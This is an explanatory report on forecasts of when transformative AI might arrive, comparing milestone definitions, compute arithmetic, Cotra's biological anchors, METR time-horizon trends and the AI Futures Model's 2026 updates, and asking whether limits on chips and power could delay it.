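# When transformative AI might arrive, and whether limits on computing infrastructure could delay it

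## What do forecasters mean by transformative AI, and why does computing capacity matter to them?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No existing system has had an effect on that scale. AI researchers, forecasters and developers disagree about when one might, with estimates running from 2027 to the end of the century. They disagree partly about how fast research advances and partly about physical supply. Developers produce today's leading AI systems, known as models, by adjusting a neural network's billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until it performs well on huge quantities of data. This work runs on specialised chips in data centres, which need electricity, land, cooling equipment and a lot of money.

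The question is how soon transformative AI could arrive, and whether the world can build computing capacity fast enough to keep to that schedule. Both parts depend on how such AI is defined. A forecast of "human-level AI by 2030" could refer to a program that writes software inside one company, or to an economy in which machines do most of the work. The second would need vastly more electricity.

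### The capability levels that forecasts assume

Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its consequences in a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. His definition does not require a machine to be conscious or to match people at everything, so a system that greatly sped up science but remained poor at most other work could qualify.

Comparing AI's effects with the industrial revolution leaves much to judgment, so Karnofsky added a longer definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. First, AI would qualify if it could perform, without human help, all the functions of scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. Second, it would qualify if it could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or that earned over half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Third,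 it would qualify if surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology became the main driver of the transition. Karnofsky thought anything meeting the longer definition would quite likely meet the short one, though neither strictly implies the other. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who come across the short definition without knowing the organisation's work misunderstand it.

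In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, counted AI as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster. The economy would then double in about two and a half years instead of about 25.

The better-known phrase "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, has no settled meaning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind described five levels of AGI, the lowest of which included the chatbots of that time. Most forecasters therefore write their own definition.

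AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and "full automation of labour". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers, first used this wording, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used it again with a sample of 2,778. Metaculus, a website that gathers forecasts from the public, needs outcomes that a judge can check, so its questions on the first "weakly general" and first "general" AI system define each by a list of tests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its standing panel of experts, uses a definition with a price cap.

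The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what happens to the staff of an AI company. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives technical definitions of Automated Coder (AC), Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines SAR and TED-AI in simpler words.

| Level | Author | Definition | Physical work? | Deployment, or one working system? |
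|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Karnofsky, for Open Philanthropy | AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution" | Not necessarily | A real effect on the world; the longer definition also accepts some capabilities before wide use |
| Transformative AI | Cotra, speaking to Filan | AI that makes economic growth ten times faster | Not stated | Mass deployment |
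| High-level machine intelligence | AI Impacts, in Grace and colleagues | "Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Yes | Cheap operation must be feasible; no deployment |
| Full automation of labour | AI Impacts, in Grace and colleagues | All occupations are fully automatable: for each, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people | Yes | Cheap operation must be feasible; no deployment |
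| First "weakly general" AI | Metaculus | One system that passes a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize; scores 90% on the Winograd test of ambiguous pronouns; reaches the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics; and explores all of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | No | One working system |
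| First "general" AI | Metaculus | One system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and sound; assembles a detailed model car from instructions; averages 90% on an exam across many subjects, with at least 75% in each; and solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Yes, the model car | One working system |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No | On sale and below the price cap; no mass use |
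| Automated Coder (AC) | AI Futures Project | AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | No | One system inside one company |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Lifland and colleagues | AI for which a company would rather keep only automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | No | One system inside one company |
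| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Lifland and colleagues | AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work | No | One system, with enough compute to do a part of the work |
| Superintelligence | Nick Bostrom, quoted by Open Philanthropy | An intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" | Not stated | One working system |

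Physical work is the main difference between these levels. HLMI covers every task, so it requires machines that can do a plumber's or a surgeon's job. Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take about 17 years to become able to wire a new house, longer than for nearly all the other tasks on the list. TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI exclude such work. If robotics lags far behind software, TED-AI could exist for years before HLMI does.

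The definitions also differ on price. An AI system that did an accountant's work at four times an accountant's cost would fall within the Forecasting Research Institute's cap but fail the HLMI condition, and few firms would buy it for ordinary bookkeeping. The Metaculus levels have no price condition and are the least connected to economic use. Models already on sale can handle several of the tests for "weakly general" AI, and much of the remaining difficulty is getting a single system to pass all of them, including the Atari game.

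At the upper end, the term "superintelligence" is vague about how far a system must exceed people. The AI Futures Project tries to specify this in its model by requiring the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. A simulation can use this definition, but nobody has a scale for measuring such a gap across all professions.

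### Why people who name different years may agree

Forecasters with identical expectations can appear to disagree if they are asked about different milestones. Two forecasters might both think that an AI company will automate its own research in 2029, that robots and data centres will spread over the following decade, and that economic growth will reach ten times its old rate in 2040. If a journalist asked one about SAR and the other about Cotra's transformative AI, the first would say 2029 and the second 2040.

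In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists several events that people have in mind when they talk about "timelines", including the development of a system with a given ability, a visible effect on the physical world, the removal of humans from AI research, and the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Definitions of the same term also differ. Karnofsky's 2016 post mentions an older meaning of "high-level machine intelligence", under which AI need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human. AI Impacts uses the term for machines that beat people at every task and cost less.

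The AI Impacts surveys show how much wording can matter even when definitions nearly coincide. Grace and colleagues found an even chance of HLMI by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116. The two dates should be closer, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. The gap persisted in the survey's next round, in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results published by Portfolio, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of all occupations, a difference of 56 years.

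Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering about full automation, respondents had to consider particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking through these cases may have made full automation seem more distant. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have pictured employers replacing their staff, despite the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

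The form of the question also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance, and asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within a given number of years. The 50 per cent point was 17 years away for the group that gave years and 34 years away for the group that gave probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that optimists about AI are more likely to take part. A single survey date therefore deserves little weight. A change between two rounds that used the same wording is better evidence, because the wording probably distorts both rounds in a similar way.

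Unstated conditions can add to the confusion. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so someone who expects governments to intervene could accept their technical reasoning and still predict a later year.

Some disagreement remains after all of these corrections. Lifland and colleagues each consider it likely that SAR will arrive in 2027, whereas Mowshowitz, using the same term in the same month, puts the chance below 50 per cent. Forecasters also disagree about what would follow. Mowshowitz expects that a company with a SAR would quickly obtain TED-AI or superintelligence by having the SAR build better AI. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 simulations, going from SAR to superintelligence took months in some runs, while in others the acceleration faded until the company had more computing capacity.

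### What compute is, and what AI companies use it for

Compute is the field's shorthand for computing capacity. Its basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Total FLOP measures how much computation is done, and FLOP per second measures how fast. Analysts also measure compute by the number of chips or the electrical power they draw.

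Training compute is the work that goes into making a model. For the models behind modern chatbots, engineers estimate it with a simple rule: about six operations for each parameter and each token of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. In symbols,

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model that uses one trillion parameters for each token and trains on 83 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 8.3 × 10^13, or about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is close to outside estimates for the largest training runs of 2025. The rule covers only the stage in which a model learns from existing text. Later stages, in which the model is trained on its own attempts at problems, require additional computing.

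Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, roughly two operations per parameter per token. One answer takes very little compute, but the total rises with the number of users and the length of the tasks they give the model. Any forecast in which AI does a large part of the world's work therefore depends largely on inference compute.

Researchers also need experiment compute, which they use for the many smaller runs that test ideas before a large one. It matters especially in forecasts of AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project separates coding from what it calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In its model, better automated coding speeds up research a good deal at first, but further improvements help less and less because the company has a limited number of chips for experiments. Better taste partly relieves the shortage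 because each experiment yields more.

The same chips can mostly serve all of these purposes, so a company has to divide its chips among them. Chips used to answer customers' questions earn revenue today but contribute little to next year's model.

Forecasters rely on compute partly because they can measure it from records of chips, electricity and spending, whereas no one can measure how far research is from a missing insight. Cotra based her method on this. She estimated how much compute it would take to train one model that would transform the economy if many copies were put to work, and used the date when someone could afford that compute as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck to progress and so turns a vague question into one about a measurable quantity.

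Cotra acknowledged that this substitution has limits. Several specialised models might together transform the economy before any single model could. Developers might also have enough compute but lack the data or practice environments that training requires. The uncertainty in her estimate of the compute needed spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

AI researchers give only moderate support to the idea that computing is the main driver of AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked them to imagine that the past decade had brought half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, cheaper computing, training data, funding and better algorithms. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most. But they gave substantial weight to all five inputs, which Grace and colleagues took as evidence against cheap computing being the dominant cause.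 They also suspected that some respondents had misread the question, because unusually many answers were exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

Effective compute is the usual way to put hardware and algorithms on one scale:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency.

A new training method that reaches the same performance with half the operations doubles effective compute without any new chips. Open Philanthropy's compute-centric framework counts software progress this way. It assumes that some very large amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and it treats every later software improvement as a reduction in that amount. This simplification is convenient, but it implies that enough hardware could always have made up for missing ideas, and people who believe current methods lack something essential will reject that.

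The formula also shows why a chip shortage would not necessarily stop progress. Algorithms could keep improving while the shortage limited physical compute, and in most of the AI Futures Project's simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. One main reason estimates of a shortage's effect differ is that they make different assumptions about how strongly software progress depends on hardware.

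### From a gigawatt to a training run

The table below converts gigawatts, the usual unit in news about data centres, into FLOP, the usual unit in forecasts of AI capability. The example is a site with one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The chips are from Nvidia's GB200 generation, which the company sells in racks of 72.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
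|---|---|---|
| Power that reaches the computers | Cooling and electrical losses add 20% to the computers' own use | 1,000 MW ÷ 1.2 = 833 MW |
| Number of chips | 2 kW per chip, including its share of processors, networking and storage | 833 MW ÷ 2 kW ≈ 417,000 chips |
| Maximum speed | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, with 16-bit numbers | ≈ 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP per second |
| Speed in practice | Training achieves 40% of the maximum | ≈ 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second |
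| Length of the run | The whole site works on it without interruption | 5 × 10^26 ÷ 4.2 × 10^20 ≈ 1.2 million seconds, or 14 days |

The two-kilowatt figure is slightly more than a rack draws per chip, to allow for equipment elsewhere in the building. The 40 per cent utilisation reflects the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or each other. Meta reported between 38 and 43 per cent for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. At 30 per cent, the run would last about 18 days. Chips of this generation work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a developer who could train entirely in that format at the same utilisation would finish in a week.

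Few companies would devote a whole site to one run. Spread over 90 days, the same run would use about 155 megawatts, leaving the rest of the gigawatt for experiments and customers. A run ten times as large would occupy the entire site for four and a half months. One gigawatt is therefore more than enough to train a 2025-scale model, and the pressure on supply comes from the growth of training runs and from companies' other uses for the chips.

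The lowest of Cotra's three estimates based on a model roughly the size of the human brain was about 10^31 FLOP with 2020 methods. The gigawatt site, running at 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, would need about 760 years to do that much computation. Anyone who accepts that estimate and still expects transformative AI within a decade or two must be counting on much more efficient algorithms, far more hardware, or both.

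### One laboratory or a whole economy

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones within a single company so that they require only a small share of that company's compute. An Automated Coder must replace the company's programmers while using no more than 5 per cent of its compute. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) may use a further 1 per cent for research judgment. For a company with one gigawatt of computing capacity, the two shares total about 60 megawatts, leaving 94 per cent for experiments, training and customers.

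TED-AI has a looser compute limit. In the 2025 version, the system must be able to automate 95 per cent of the jobs that Americans do remotely, but not all at once. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs with half of the AI compute in the United States. If the need for compute rises in proportion to the number of jobs, a system that only just met this condition would need about five times the country's entire stock to do all of them together. TED-AI could therefore exist while most office workers kept their jobs because there were too few chips to replace them.

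Cotra's figures allow a rough estimate of the difference in scale. She put the computing power of the human brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second, and her median guess was that a transformative model built with the methods of 2020 would need ten times as much. If each AI worker needs 10^16 FLOP per second, the equivalent of 5,000 researchers would need 5 × 10^19, about an eighth of the gigawatt site's capacity. The equivalent of 100 million workers would need some 2,400 such sites, which would draw about five times as much electricity as the whole United States uses on average (a little under 500 gigawatts).

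These absolute numbers are uncertain. Cotra gave the brain estimate a margin of a couple of orders of magnitude, software can work around the clock, and chips and algorithms have improved since 2020. The ratio between the two cases is much more reliable because it depends only on the number of workers. The economy needs 20,000 times as much inference compute as the laboratory, however much each AI worker requires. A shortage of power or chips could therefore delay a tenfold rise in growth by years while barely changing the date of SAR. The delay would be shorter if the automated researchers found ways to run each AI worker on less compute, and a company facing such a shortage would have a strong incentive to assign them that work.

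## How do forecasters turn trends into an arrival date?

Most forecasters choose a quantity that has grown steadily, estimate the value it would have at the milestone, and calculate when it would reach that value. Cotra used the compute needed to train a model. Others use the length of the tasks that models can complete, and the AI Futures Project now relies mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers. In every case, forecasters know the past trend much better than the value at the milestone.

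### Biological anchors

Cotra wrote her forecast in 2020 as a draft report for Open Philanthropy. Nobody then had a long record of AI performance on realistic work, so she used biology to estimate how much computation intelligence requires. She called these estimates biological anchors.

Her lowest anchor was the computation that one brain performs between birth and adulthood. At 10^15 FLOP per second for about a billion seconds (32 years), that comes to 10^24 FLOP. Her highest was the computation that all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. The anchors in between were several estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size, and one based on the amount of information in the human genome. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them into a probability distribution for the compute required with 2020 methods.

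The second half of the method estimates what a developer could afford. Transformative AI becomes affordable when

budget × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency ≥ FLOP required with 2020 methods.

Suppose the requirement is 10^34 FLOP and a developer can afford 10^26, a gap of eight orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. At rates close to Cotra's central assumptions, budgets double every two years, while hardware and algorithms each double in efficiency every two and a half years. Together, these trends narrow the gap by 0.39 orders of magnitude a year and close it in a little over 20 years. If budgets stopped growing at the start, the gap would narrow by only 0.24 orders of magnitude a year and take 33 years to close.

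Cotra did this calculation across her whole distribution and arrived at a median of about 2050, which she moved up to 2040 two years later. Her method can include limits on compute directly, as a ceiling on spending. Its weakest part is her estimate of the compute required. At the faster rate above, each extra order of magnitude adds about two and a half years, so the 17 orders between the lowest and highest anchors add more than 40 years. Better forecasts of chip prices would hardly narrow that range, and we can't tell from biology which anchor is right.

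### Extending the time-horizon trend

METR, where Cotra now works, measures performance directly. Its researchers give a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that people have also completed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that they score each task's difficulty by how long people took. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour, though the model may finish them in minutes.

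To extrapolate, a forecaster counts the doublings that remain:

time to target = doubling time × log2(target horizon ÷ current horizon).

METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in early 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The table starts from 16 hours in April 2026 and uses two doubling times: seven months, which METR first reported in 2025, and four months, which fits more recent models.

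| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months: mid-2027 | 24 months: spring 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months: summer 2028 | 49 months: spring 2030 |

The two rates give dates ten months apart for the work-month and 21 months apart for the work-year, because an error in the doubling time adds up with each doubling. The dates spread further if the doubling time changes. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, a model would reach the work-year in 21 months instead of 28. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into 40 months. Forecasters disagree strongly about whether to expect such a speed-up, and the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to settle it.

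The starting point is also uncertain. In May 2026 METR warned that horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A model that completes nearly every task in the set would get similar results whether its horizon was 20 hours or 100.

METR has since extended the task set, and published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 1.3 doublings above 16 hours. At a doubling every four months, a model should have reached 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI began to release Astra. The seven-month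 rate would have given January 2027, so the newer measurement favours the faster trend. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it will reach a work-month in April 2027 and a work-year in May 2028. But METR changed the tasks between the two measurements, and the human times for the longest new ones are estimates.

Forecasters must still decide what horizon a milestone requires, and they mostly guess. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had thought an Automated Coder (AC) would need a horizon of three years at 80 per cent success. He reduced this to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. If horizons double every four months, this change brings the AC's arrival date forward by more than six months.

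The success rate matters about as much. Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success but only about four hours at 80 per cent, a difference of two doublings. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 per cent is a low bar and that nobody has comparable data for 95 or 99 per cent. His objection is strongest for work in which mistakes are serious or hard to notice. It is weaker when a computer can check the result, because a user can then run the model several times and keep the attempt that works.

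METR's new tasks include some that no program can check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would need to be good at this kind of judgment, so a horizon measured mostly on checkable tasks probably makes SAR look closer than it is.

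Horizon extrapolation is also less useful for studying shortages because its formula has no term for compute. The trend comes from years when developers' stocks of chips grew very quickly, and extending it means assuming that whatever drove it will continue.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems on which developers compare models, are tidier than most jobs. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* raised this problem when the best systems had horizons of about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still write them themselves. Slow adoption could explain some of this, but the essay argues that limits in the systems' abilities matter more.

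In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam estimated AI's time horizon on tasks that came up in OpenAI's and Google's own research work, using success rates the companies had published. At 80 per cent success, he calculated a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools.

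For comparison, he estimated horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as their real-task figures of only minutes.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay a forecast, by about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. But Naam claims that the gap is growing, in which case adding a couple of years would not be enough to correct the forecast. He writes that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

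In OpenAI's figures, how fast agents' time horizon grows depends on the success rate chosen. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the two points for each month gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The same curves give an 80 per cent horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is much slower growth.

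This calculation is rough, because two points are too few to show whether the curve has the right shape, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of task lengths used. But it suggests how both camps could be right about the same progress. Agents became much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones, for reasons that may have little to do with length. OpenAI's results by type of work are consistent with this explanation. TechRadar reports a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the software that serves models to users.

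Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a much smaller gap than Naam does. It puts horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at two or three times shorter than on METR's set, with the difference not growing quickly. On software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, it puts the 50 per cent horizon about 20 times above METR's, although its author had expected a factor of four. Redwood offers the two-to-threefold figure as an impression, and Naam's company data are better evidence on that point. Together, the estimates imply that a single model's horizon can vary by a factor of 40 or more depending on the kind of work, so a single time horizon is a poor guide to when AI could replace a whole staff.

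METR and the AI Futures Project had both expected some difference. As Naam acknowledges, METR knew that its human times came from generally skilled programmers and that an expert in a task's field might be up to ten times as fast. The AI Futures Project had stopped relying on horizons alone three months before his essay appeared.

### The AI Futures Model

The project's model simulates many futures, each with different values for the uncertain quantities. In each simulation, chips, human researchers and better algorithms raise effective compute, which makes the best AI more capable. More capable AI takes over more of the coding and research, so algorithms improve faster and the loop repeats. The model would represent a compute shortage as slower growth in chips for training and experiments.

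*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) displays the model's scale for ability in ECI points. Every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August the researchers set the current level at 161 and current growth at 15 points a year. Estimating how much effective compute an AC would need is the hard part. The three researchers use three methods, or anchors, and each assigns his own weights to them.

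The time horizon was the original anchor, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that this measure has "huge weaknesses" and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an AC.

Their preferred anchor is now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the quantity uplift − 1. In the simplest version,

time to AC = doubling time × log2((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)).

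Kokotajlo's central estimates in August were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. People who work with AI coding tools every day disagree widely about today's uplift. METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought the result was biased downward because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey in April. With the other two estimates unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 today would move the date to May 2029, and an uplift of 4 would move it to September 2027.

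The doubling time also depends on staff surveys. Anthropic's employees reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means that uplift − 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. If workers overrated AI's help by a constant proportion, this would not distort the doubling time much, but growing enthusiasm would make it look too short.

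Revenue is the third anchor. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The researchers extend that relationship and guess how much such a company would be earning when it first had an AC. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, competition and the share of chips that a company reserves for customers, so someone who knew the company's exact revenue for 2028 would still have to guess whether it had an AC.

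Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three anchors, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. The researchers tried not to look at results while choosing the inputs, but they acknowledge they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

Judgment also accounts for much of the difference between the researchers. In August, after all adjustments, the median date for AC was November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland's 80 per cent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. He pushed his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70 per cent chance of AC by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60 per cent.

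After AC, the outcome depends largely on research taste. In the model, taste varies among people, and AI's taste improves as effective compute grows. Lifland's central estimate is that the best human researchers' taste makes their experiments about four times as productive as a median researcher's. If AI's taste improves quickly, each improvement in algorithms produces an AI that is better at finding the next one. If it improves slowly, the company runs short of experiment compute first and progress slows.

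The AI Futures researchers disagree about this speed too. Kokotajlo sets the rate at which research taste improves at 3, while Lifland raised his value from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing early results from a test of research taste. In August they also began accounting for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from most new algorithms. This delay makes the fastest simulated accelerations less likely.

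### The update of 10 November 2026

In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They then forecast SAR in six ways.

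| Method | Calculation | Date for SAR | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line until AI's taste is good enough | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty in the inputs | How good AI's taste is today |
| Labour uplift | Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 | Staff judge their own speed-up correctly |
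| Automation levels | Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones |
| Uplift per ECI point | Extend the growth in the extra uplift that each ECI point brings | December 2027 if staff reports are accurate; July 2027 if all meaningful automation came in the past 12 months | A short-lived change in a trend will continue |
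| Tom Davidson's simple model | Assume that AI can keep accelerating software progress without more chips | Some time in 2027 | The software feedback loop sustains itself |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keep only simulations in which AI-attributable acceleration is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) | The model is still sound after failing to foresee that figure |

The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. In the simulations that pass the filter, AI's research taste is already high, typically matching a median human researcher's in September 2026. AI also speeds up its own development further in these simulations, which the straight-line method leaves out. When Lifland and colleagues also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the predictions moved later. This second filter removed most of the simulations that reached 1.7 in November, because they had been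 below 1.2 in May.

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they share much of their evidence. The automation levels, the staff reports and METR's estimate all describe Anthropic, mostly over the past year. If Anthropic had an exceptional year, or if its staff and its AI models overrate how much work AI is doing, several of the dates would be wrong in the same direction. Outsiders also cannot check the most important input. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the main evidence from METR's published assessment, saying it could help competitors.

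The straight-line, uplift and automation-level methods also leave out any further acceleration from automated research, so their dates are too late if AI makes research steadily faster.

After considering all this, all the forecasters thought SAR was likely in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. This was a very large change for Lifland, whose median forecast in August for AC, an easier milestone than SAR, had been January 2030.

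Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the new evidence should have changed people's views less. He points out that six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He thinks many forecasters were correcting for not having believed what the companies had already published.

### What the model's miss says about it

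What METR seemed to find had been very unlikely under the AI Futures Model less than three months before the November update. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the probability of an AI-attributable acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was under 4 per cent, and it was lower with the other two sets.

Bad luck could explain an outcome with a 4 per cent chance, and so could an error in the observation. METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration between 1.3 and 3. At the bottom of that range, if AI were still responsible for 80 per cent of the speed-up, AI alone would account for an acceleration of only about 1.2. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, AI's share is smaller, and so is the model's error.

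The remaining possibility is that the model is wrong about how automation speeds up research. Lifland and colleagues considered several changes to its inputs and structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research whose private estimates had informed the August forecast, was also surprised. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

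The miss matters most for the February 2027 date. Filtering is a sound way to learn from new data if the model describes the process correctly and only its inputs are uncertain. Here the filter discards more than 96 per cent of the simulations and bases its forecast on the rest. Those simulations reached 1.7 through causes included in the model, such as unusually rapid gains in research taste. If Anthropic sped up for a different reason, such as a one-time jump from Mythos Preview or a large increase in spending, they match the November figure but follow the wrong path afterwards. A surprise this large makes such a mismatch more likely, so the filtered date deserves less confidence than its use of the latest evidence might suggest.

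The project's dates also depend heavily on modelling choices. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a December 2025 revision that moved the median for full coding automation three to five years later than in the model behind *AI 2027*, mainly because the researchers had changed the model. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update moved the whole group's expected dates much earlier still. Changes of several years in both directions within twelve months suggest that the real uncertainty is at least several years, whatever range any one version produces.

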